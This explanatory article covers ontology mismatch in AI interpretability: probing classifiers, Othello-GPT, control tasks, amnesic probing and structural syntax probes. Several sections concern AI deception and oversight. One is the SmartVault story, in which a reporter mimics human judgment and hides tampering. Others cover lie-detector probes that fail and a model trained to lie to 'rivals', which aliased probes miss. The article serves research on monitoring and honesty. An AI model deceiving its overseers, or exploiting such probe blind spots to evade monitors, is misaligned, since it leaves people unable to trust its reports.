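# Ontology mismatch between a model's internal variables and human concepts

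## Probes, reporters and internal variables

Ontology mismatch occurs when human concepts do not correspond cleanly to the variables that an AI model computes with. People describe the world using concepts such as "diamond" and "robber", while a neural network represents it with whatever quantities helped it do well in training, which may or may not match those concepts. The difference becomes a practical problem when a researcher wants to find out what a model has learned, because both the question and the answer have to be in human terms.

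Two groups of researchers have studied this problem using a model's internal numbers. Computational linguists have spent about a decade checking whether language models contain grammatical categories. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, have asked how to get true answers from a model that has more information than the person asking.

### Activations

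A language model uses arithmetic to predict what comes next in a text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then produces words from them. Othello-GPT, a very small model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues built for *Emergent World Representations* (2022), predicts moves in the board game Othello. Each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers for every move so far, so thirty moves into a game there are 122,880 activations, none of them labeled.

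Some internal variables carry information that people can recognise, because tracking whatever makes the next item more or less likely improves a network's predictions. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives an early example from Word2Vec, a simple network that learns to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. It represents each word as a list of numbers, and it learns these lists without any labels for gender or tense. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "queen". Similarly, the step from "walk" to "walked" is parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam".

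Othello makes a cleaner test than language because the board is an exact record of the hidden facts. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid, and every move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues trained their model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. To test whether it had memorised the games, they trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removes a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was 0.02%.

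Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are where, so it is reasonable to guess that the network works out the position from the moves and stores it somewhere in those thousands of numbers. We need a tool to check this guess.

### The probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) developed the linear version for image classifiers. Language researchers had been doing something similar since 2015. The standard example is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on.

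Write x for the activations that a language model produces at one layer for one word in its sentence, and y for the word's part of speech. The probe is then

P(y | x) = softmax(Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights with one row per category and b is a list of constants, which many papers leave out. Each row of W multiplies the activations and adds up the result, so each category gets a score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The category with the highest probability is the probe's answer.

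To fit W and b, the researcher needs text in which people have already tagged every word. The researcher runs the text through the language model, saves the activations, trains the probe on most of the examples and tests it on the rest. The language model's weights stay frozen throughout. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), which uses 17 part-of-speech categories, gives this as the reason for trusting the result. Only the probe learns, and it is too simple to work out much grammar alone. If it can tell the noun in "a long walk" from the verb in "they walk home", then the activations for "walk" must already differ between the two sentences in a way that tracks the grammar.

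*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the set-up more generally. An original model f computes an intermediate representation f_l(x) at layer l for an input x, and a probing classifier g maps f_l(x) to a property z. The property can be anything with labels, but it is usually linguistic. Critics dispute how much a high score for g proves about f.

A probe's score measures how accessible a property is to a certain kind of classifier. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers because they take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. When they probed ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probe's error rate fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output. This happened even though each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so it cannot contain any information about the input that the earlier layer lacked.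 Alain and Bengio explain this with the example of a lion photograph, whose raw bytes contain the lion in full, though a person looking at a printout of them would not recognize it quickly. A property that some probe can predict is called "decodable", whether or not the model uses it.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the Othello board as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with error rates of at least 20%, only somewhat better than the rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Adding one layer to the probe cut the error to 1.7%. They then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. In this case, then, the network was also using the information the probe had found. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025)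 ran the test on seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that these had also learned the board layout.

### The SmartVault

In all of these experiments, the experimenters already know the correct answers, such as the tags or the state of the board. Alignment researchers are concerned with cases where experimenters lack those answers. They usually introduce the problem with a story from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

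The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors and too many moving parts for a human to operate, so an AI system runs it. The core of that system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate forecast footage. The system then searches for action sequences whose forecast footage would get a good rating, and carries them out.

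Some action sequences earn a good rating in the wrong way, such as by swapping the diamond for a fake or feeding the camera a false picture. The humans see a diamond on its pedestal and approve. But the predictor forecast that footage correctly, which it could hardly have done without accounting for the tampering somewhere in its computation. If it had treated the theft as real and the camera as sound, it would have forecast an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues therefore argue that the predictor "knows" the diamond is gone, and that it would be sensible to ask it.

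A reporter is a second component, attached to the predictor and sharing its internal computation, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Structurally, it is a more elaborate probe that takes in activations and outputs statements in human terms. Like a probe, it needs labelled examples, and people can only label situations they understand. The obvious plan is to train the reporter on cases where a weak AI runs the vault, since people can follow its schemes and notice its clumsy attempts at tampering, and then hope the reporter still answers truthfully when the schemes become more sophisticated.

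But at least two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator answers by restating the predictor's own variables in human concepts. A human simulator answers with what a human would conclude from the visible evidence.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can humans check? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
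| A robber carries it off in plain view | Empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A robber takes it and clumsily hides the theft | Diamond, with obvious signs of tampering | Yes | No | No |
| A robber takes it and hides the theft perfectly | Diamond | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and humans cannot reliably label such cases for the training data. The reporters give the same answers on everything humans can check, so they get the same training score. It is unclear which one training would produce, but any error in the human labels favours the human simulator, because it would reproduce the error.

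### Ontology

Christiano and colleagues make the direct translator's task concrete by supposing that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, and each variable has probabilities for its possible values. They don't believe real networks are this tidy, but they think a training method should at least work in the tidy case.

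The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has one variable for each position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that position. The direct translator therefore searches the positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human's values covers those coordinates, and reports that value. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and applies the human's own reasoning to them.

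An ontology, in this sense, is the set of categories and variables in which a person or a model describes the world. The human's ontology here includes diamonds, packs and countries, and the predictor's includes positions and their contents. Ontology identification is the problem of finding how a model's variables correspond to human concepts. When ARC announced the report, it named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

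In the diamond example, the mapping is a short loop over coordinates. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise account of what the translating functions should do in general, or even of why such functions should exist.

Researchers found a small mismatch of this kind in a real network, Othello-GPT. Linear probes trained to classify squares as black, white or empty had peaked at about 75% accuracy. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same model but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then reached 99.6%. The network had been recording the board relative to the player about to move, which makes sense for a system that predicts moves for both sides, while the earlier probes had been trained on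 colours. A linear probe cannot convert between the two, because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can do the conversion, so the mismatch is very mild, but it still made a nearly perfect record of the board look poor.

### Three uses of "latent"

The word "latent" in "eliciting latent knowledge" causes some confusion, since people use it for three different things.

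In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity in someone's model of the world that is inferred rather than directly observed. The predictor observes only footage and actions, so its variables for what sits at each position are latent. The diamond's location is also latent in the human's model, so it matters to specify whose model is meant.

"Latent" can also describe a fact that is hidden from the person asking, such as tampering that leaves no trace on camera. Whether a fact is latent in this sense depends on what that person can observe. Adding a second camera that hasn't been tampered with may reveal a theft from the vault without changing anything inside the predictor.

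A model can have knowledge that it does not state, and researchers can measure this knowledge when they already know the right answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing correct answers with plausible wrong ones and counting the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be external, based on the probabilities the model gives to its own output, or internal, based on a linear probe on its activations. On about 1,700 questions about facts such as spouses and record labels, the internal score showed more knowledge than the external one in all three models tested. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

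*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found a similar gap in newer and larger models. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the tested facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly and 11–12% even when they could reason first.

The SmartVault combines all three: the predictor infers the theft, the camera doesn't capture it, and the forecast footage contains no sign of it. The quiz questions are much simpler. The researchers could look up who married whom, and "spouse" is already a human category, so a probe trained on known answers was enough. Christiano and colleagues rely on undisputed cases and informal signs of what a model knows, rather than a formal definition. One sign is that a feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions by doing so.

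The linguist starts with a list of categories and measures how well a probe can read each one off the activations. Someone has tagged the test sentences, so a score for nouns can be taken at face value, whether it is 97% or 60%. The elicitation researcher needs true answers, in human concepts, to particular questions, including questions that nobody can label. Even a score of 100% on the checkable cases is little evidence that the other answers are true, since a direct translator and a human simulator would both get it.

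## What it means for an internal variable to match a human concept

When a probe picks out nouns from a model's activations with 97% accuracy, something in those activations correlates with being a noun. It could be one variable that is on for nouns and off for everything else, several variables that pick out nouns only in combination, or a variable for something nouns tend to share, like coming after "the". People describe all three cases by saying that the model "has" the concept of a noun, but the probe may behave very differently on a new kind of text depending on which case it is.

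### Grades of match

Decodability is a weak test of whether an internal variable matches a human concept. A probe only has to predict labels on unseen examples more accurately than always guessing the most common label would, and a flexible enough probe can do that while relying little on the model's representations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control and subtracting that accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 97% on nouns and 95% on random labels, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorise.

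A stricter condition is that the concept is a simple function of the model's variables, meaning that a short rule computes the concept from them. Examples of such rules are the loop that finds the diamond among the SmartVault predictor's coordinates and the conversion of Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" into black and white, given whose turn it is. "Simple" has no fixed cut-off, but the rule's complexity needs some limit. Barez and colleagues cite a result that a complex enough mapping can make even a network with random weights appear to implement any causal model the researcher chooses.

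An even stricter criterion is that a single variable has the same extension as the concept, meaning that it covers the same set of cases. For the concept "noun", the variable must be on for every noun and off for every other word. If a variable meets this criterion on some set of examples, then on those examples the concept is also decodable and a simple function of the model's internal variables.

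A variable can carry information about a concept without the model using that information. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating with the map uses only the information about streets. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, and the state is part of the mechanism behind the system's robust behaviour towards the feature.

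Finally, a match can generalize, meaning that the same rule still links the variable to the concept in texts unlike those used to find the rule. Philosophers have proposed similar criteria for beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use.

### Kinds of mismatch

Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), where English has one (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026, *Xeno-Interpretability*). If a model has a variable for each Russian category and the person asking has only the English one, the model's categories are finer than the person's, and translation is easy because the answer is "blue" whenever either variable is on. If the person speaks Russian and the model has only a "blue" variable, the model's category is coarser, and no rule applied to that variable can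 recover which blue it was.

A model's categories can also cut across human ones, so that each model category contains part of each human category. For example, Othello-GPT's "mine" covers black discs on black's turn and white discs on white's turn, and "yours" covers the opposite color. Translating between the two sets of categories requires a second variable, such as whose turn it is.

The model may have nothing that varies with a given human concept, or humans may have no concept for something the model tracks. A low probe score is poor evidence that the model lacks a concept, since the probe may be too weak to detect it.

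The easiest mismatch to overlook is one where a variable and a human concept share a label but differ in meaning. A researcher finds a variable that agrees with "safe" in every case anyone checked and labels it "safe". From then on, everyone reads the label as the ordinary word, even though the variable may not match that word's meaning in the cases nobody checked.

Mismatches also occur between different sets of human concepts. Linguists describe sentence structure either as nested phrases or as links between words, and Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, point out that converting between such schemes usually relies on rules of thumb and loses information.

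### Ordinals, cardinals and the vault

A finding in *Asking without Telling* (2020) inspired this invented example. Annotators mark each number in a text as an ordinal, like "third", or a cardinal, like "three". The model tracks only whether a number is small or large. A researcher trains a probe to predict the annotators' categories, but it can do no better than to label a number "ordinal" whenever it is small.

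| Kind of mention | Training text | New text | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ordinal ("third") | 180 | 100 | Ordinal (right) |
| Large ordinal ("ninetieth") | 20 | 400 | Cardinal (wrong) |
| Small cardinal ("three") | 100 | 300 | Ordinal (wrong) |
| Large cardinal ("ninety") | 700 | 200 | Cardinal (right) |

On the training text, the probe gets 180 + 700 = 880 of the 1,000 mentions right, or 88%. Always answering "cardinal" would get 80%, so ordinals are decodable. On the new text, which might be a city guide full of addresses on 142nd Street, the same probe gets 100 + 200 = 300 right, or 30%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

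The extensions of "small" and "ordinal" were never the same. They already differed on 120 mentions in the training text, and since each size contains both kinds of number, no rule based on size alone could have been more than 88% accurate. The match did fail when the data changed, but the new text only changed how often the two differed.

A number's size still carries some information about its kind in the new text. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the training text, knowing a number's size removes about 0.33 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about its kind. In the new text, it removes 0.12 of 1 bit. The direction of the relation also changed, since 64% of small numbers are ordinals in the training text but only 25% are in the new text. A probe retrained on the new text would learn the opposite rule and score 70%, and someone who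 saw only the two training scores might conclude that the model has the concept in both texts.

Probes that work on one kind of data can fail on another. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's output is correct. Linear probes did well when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but the relation between activations and correctness appeared to change across kinds of data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B using AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on, but one trained on a type of lying where expectations are inverted scored about 0.28 on other statements.

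The same example works with "looks safe on camera" in place of "small" and "is safe" in place of "ordinal". The 100 small cardinals become thefts that leave a diamond on the screen, and the 20 large ordinals become cases where a dirty lens hides a safe diamond. If the labels are right, the arithmetic is the same, including the drop to 30% when hidden thefts become common. But an annotator can recognize "ninetieth" as an ordinal in any text, while nobody can recognize a perfectly hidden theft from the footage. Annotators would label those 100 cases "safe", and if the dirty lens also fools them, their labels would match how the diamond looks on camera every time. These labeling errors would raise the probe's score from 88% to 100%.

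Another difference is that the number model had no variable for ordinals, whereas the vault's predictor may well track the real diamond. If it does, the probe is reading the wrong variable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) builds a small version of this situation. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the task calls for are therefore always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could be reading either, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing".

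For a Gemma-2-9B model trained to lie to rivals every time, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals. It ranked them almost exactly backwards, so it scored 0.994 as a probe for the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations. That probe had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole gain. It may also be decoding a retained copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit. Still, the true bit could be decoded from the activations, and a researcher who looked only at the first probe might have concluded that the model had erased it. Ally-trained probes don't always rank rival conversations backwards. In two models that gave rivals the same answer every time, they scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

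Researchers can distinguish between rival concepts by testing a variable on cases where those concepts give different answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to eight published probes for truth, lying and deception. One test uses a prompt that requests the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, followed by either "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but obeys it. Two other tests separate truth from what the model is likely to say and from the beliefs of a character it is playing. All eight probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe, whose training data included true answers that broke instructions, passed all three. This is encouraging, but the probe could still be tracking some other concept that these tests don't separate from truth.

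### Testing for use

To find out whether a model uses a variable, researchers change it and watch the output. In 2020 Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a way to do this by deletion in *Amnesic Probing*. They began with an ordinary linear probe for a property such as part of speech. For a property with two values, the probe's weights w define a single direction among the activations h, and the researcher subtracts whatever part of h lies along it:

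h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Once its directions are removed, the probe can no longer tell the two values apart. A new probe may still find traces of the distinction in other directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained another, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed what was left to the model's word-prediction layer. As a control, they separately removed the same number of random directions.

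Probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, could find the start and end of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, against about 59% for guessing. Deleting that information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3%. Deleting coarse part-of-speech categories cut it to 62%, while random deletion left it at 90%. So both properties were easy to decode, but the last step of prediction depended on only one of them, part of speech. However, when the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a percentage point.

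However, the method can remove too much. BERT's activations have 768 numbers per word, and deleting dependency labels (the grammatical links between words) removed 738 directions, leaving only 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that for dependency labels and fine-grained parts of speech, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion. The paper then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per category, based on the difference between that category's average activations and those of the other categories. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

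| Property deleted | Original method (2020) | Random control | Mean projection (2025) | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 7% | 12% | 79% | 94% |
| Fine part of speech | 12% | 56% | 65% | 94% |
| Coarse part of speech | 62% | 90% | 87% | 94% |

The claim that BERT uses grammatical categories is now better supported, but the effect is much smaller, since removing the dependency labels lowers performance by about 15 points rather than 87.

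When a researcher deletes information from a model, unchanged performance is harder to interpret than a drop in performance. As Barez and colleagues note, the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another route, so unchanged performance does not prove that the model wasn't using the deleted information.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct matter to the model's answers. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 2 of the top 16 were on both lists. Deleting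 shared features flipped the model's answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. On a held-out split, the gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower, 12% against 8.5%.

In one run, removing a "deception" signal from a model instructed to answer falsely did not improve its accuracy. Of the 90 answers that flipped, 86 went from "True" to "False". The shared features do have a function in the model, which is to push it towards saying "True", but calling that function "truth" overstates it.

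Models can also use information that a probe barely detects. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count shapes and then copied activations between images. In the middle layers, copying the activations for a single shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though linear probes could not accurately decode the count there. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from those same places with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations did not change the answer, so choosing where to intervene by probe score alone would have led to the wrong layers.

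An intervention also has to distinguish the concept from others that could explain the same result. Changing the small/large variable in the number model would alter its predictions, and a researcher who had labelled that variable "ordinal" could take this as confirmation. A better test would swap activations between "third" and "three", which refer to the same number. "The third" calls for a singular noun and "the three" for a plural, so the swap should change the next word if the model uses the ordinal/cardinal distinction, but not if it tracks only size.

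### Identifying a variable and interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between identifying an internal representation and interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, reproduce its pattern of activity, and intervene on it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human concepts which distinction it encodes. By these definitions, the researcher who mislabelled the variable in the number model identified a real representation but interpreted it wrongly.

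Researchers can identify a variable without matching it to a human concept. A number and a set of coordinates are enough to refer to it, and researchers can test whether the model uses it and whether it is stable across contexts without naming it. Decodability and sameness of extension, however, are always relative to labels that people supply. Even after a variable is identified, its interpretation can remain open, because several descriptions may fit the same causal evidence. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature labeled "borzoi detector", where the label may partly reflect the choices of the person who wrote it.

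Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for variables that researchers could identify but never adequately interpret. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be tracking something more exact for which people have no concept. They also suspect that researchers mostly find familiar concepts because those are what their methods look for.

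### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues use set theory to show that some properties of a network's internal states have no finite description, provided the set Z of possible states at one point in the network is infinite. A property here is any subset of Z, such as the states where the activation along some direction exceeds a threshold. A description, whether in English, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols, and all finite strings can be put in one numbered list. No numbered list can contain every subset of Z. Given any list of subsets, we can pick a sequence of different states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and form a new subset that contains zₙ exactly when the nth subset on the list does not. This new subset differs from every subset on the list, so there are more properties than descriptions.

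The proof is sound, but the only fact it uses about neural networks is that they have infinitely many states, so it works equally well for an idealised mercury thermometer. Some sets of temperatures can't be described by any finite string, and nobody thinks a thermometer represents those sets.

Real networks have finitely many states because computers store activations with limited precision. With N possible states there are 2^N properties, and each has a finite description, even if it is just a list of the states that have the property. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and rely instead on the length of the descriptions. A single activation stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 values and so up to 2^65,536 properties, of which fewer than 2^1,000 have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. But almost all the rest are arbitrary sets of values, and there is no reason to expect training to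 pick them out.

A more direct objection to the infinite version is that a trained network is itself a finite file of weights and code. Any distinction its later layers draw, such as which states lead it to answer "yes", can therefore be described finitely by the file and an instruction to run it. So if a property strictly has no description, no actual model could use it in this way.

But having a file of several billion numbers isn't the same as understanding a concept. A model could well depend on a variable that is describable in principle but that no person will ever understand, and the counting argument doesn't show whether any model does. Pierucci and colleagues leave this as an empirical question and propose to search for variables that recur across contexts and have reliable causal effects, while every human label for them fits badly or keeps changing. Even then, it would be hard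 to tell whether a variable was alien or whether nobody had yet tried the right concept. For example, the labels "black" and "white" fitted Othello-GPT's record of the board badly, but "mine" and "yours" turned out to fit better.

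## The categories a linguistic probe takes as given

A linguistic probe gets its categories from a formalism, which is a scheme of categories and annotation rules that linguists devised. The Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that linguists annotated by hand, sorts words into 45 parts of speech. A probe trained on those tags has to give every word one of the 45, whatever the model's own variables are like. Its score measures how well the activations fit the scheme, and a claim about the model needs further argument.

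Researchers often skip that argument. As Kulmizev and Nivre describe the practice, high accuracy on held-out text counts as showing that a property is decodable, and that in turn counts as showing that the model has learned it. For dependency relations, the grammatical links between words, the full inference goes roughly like this:

1. A probe recovers the dependency links in new sentences from a model's activations, much better than simple baselines do.
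2. The links come from the activations and not from what the probe learned in its own training.
3. The probe is reading dependency links in particular, not something that tends to accompany them.
4. The model therefore represents dependency relations.

Whether the model also uses them is a separate question, which takes interventions to answer.

### Trees as distances

The best-known evidence that a probe can recover dependency links comes from *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019), which probed BERT and ELMo, two 2018 language models trained on plain text without parse trees. A companion post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, explains the idea with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef is the one who has no food. A dependency tree captures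 this by linking "was" directly to "chef". "Store" is four links from "was", by way of "chef", "ran" and "to".

Anyone who knows the number of links between every pair of words can rebuild the tree, because neighbours are exactly the pairs at distance one. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for the tree in distances. Let h_i and h_j be the activations for two words in a sentence, and let B be a table of weights. The probe's distance is

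d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

In other words, subtract one word's activations from the other's, multiply the difference by B, square each resulting number and add them up. Training adjusts B to bring this squared distance as close as possible to d_T(i, j), the number of links between the two words in the treebank's tree. For each sentence s, it reduces

(1/|s|²) Σ |d_T(i, j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)²|

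where the sum runs over all pairs of words and |s| is the length of the sentence. The same B has to work for every sentence.

Squared distances worked better than unsquared ones, and Hewitt and Manning left the reason open. One possible reason is that squared distance can match the number of links between two words in the tree. If every link were a step of length one, at right angles to all the others, two words four links apart would be √4 = 2 apart in a straight line, and their squared distance would be 4.

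To recover a tree, they linked all the words of a sentence so that the total distance was as small as possible, then counted how many links matched the treebank. A second probe predicted each word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed activations. These depths also identify the root, the word at the top of the tree.

| Source of the predicted tree | Correct links | Correct root |
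|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, before any context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| ELMo's word vectors plus an untrained context layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The untrained context layer is the most useful comparison, because it has the same architecture as ELMo's first layer but random weights. The probe recovers 60% of the links from it, so it can get a good part of an English parse tree from the words and their order. Training adds 17 to 23 points. The tree also needs few dimensions. BERT-large has 1,024 activations per word at each layer, but letting B keep more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain.

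These scores ignore the direction of each link and its label, such as "subject". Hewitt and Manning note that a deep neural network probe would almost certainly parse better, but they chose a restricted probe to test the narrow hypothesis that one linear map turns distances between activations into distances in the tree. According to the companion post, any such study shows whether a model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract, which is only a stand-in for whether the model has learned it.

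### Control tasks

A probe that predicts grammar correctly may have learned the grammar during its own training rather than extracted it from the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the random-label check mentioned earlier to measure this. Each word in the vocabulary gets one random tag, which stays the same in every sentence, so "walk" might always be tagged "preposition". Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. For dependency links, each word gets one of three rules at random: always link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

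They tested probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real links | Random links | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The larger probe was a tenth of a point more accurate on real tags and more than 20 points more accurate on random ones. It predicted random links slightly more accurately than grammatical ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on tags to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy, which means much of its capacity was unnecessary.

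In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, where the treebank has a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe found "ends in -s" and "is a name" separately in the activations and combined them itself. If so, the "plural name" category belonged to the probe and not to ELMo. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

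Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but it was more selective on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the original words, so the probe there may have relied more on recognising each word.

Pimentel and colleagues, whose own proposal comes next, made the two main criticisms of the method in 2020. They argued that random tags remove the ambiguity that makes tagging a linguistic task, since "love" becomes always a noun or always a verb, and that penalising memorisation is odd when learning a language involves memorising thousands of words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a further problem. Its method, which replaces the separate classifier with a prompt, scored 74% on random tags, less than 20 points below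 its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't help with random labels, so any accuracy on them must come from the probe.

A control task shows how much of a probe's score its capacity could explain, but capacity may actually explain less. A probe that can memorise 93% of random tags might still use real structure when it is available. Capacity is less of a concern for the structural probe, which did so badly on ELMo's context-free vectors that it evidently can't learn to parse from just any representation.

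Control tasks remain in regular use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one for part-of-speech tags. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will still produce a correct answer when researchers copy them elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat the control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. This design is better than a generic random task because it targets a specific rival explanation.

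### The information-theoretic argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between finding structure and learning the task. Let T be a word's tag and R its activations. Their mutual information is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag and H(T | R) is what remains of it once the activations are known. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly. But a probe's average error, in bits, can never be lower than it, so every probe gives a minimum for the information in the activations. A better probe gives a tighter minimum. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can build, however large, since a weak one only underestimates what is there.

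Like the layers of ResNet-50, BERT's activations can't contain information that their input lacks. If no two sentences produce identical activations, which is a mild assumption, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the activations, so they contain no less information either. A perfect probe would then do exactly as well on BERT's activations as on plain text. Its accuracy would measure how fully English sentences determine English grammar and reveal nothing about BERT.

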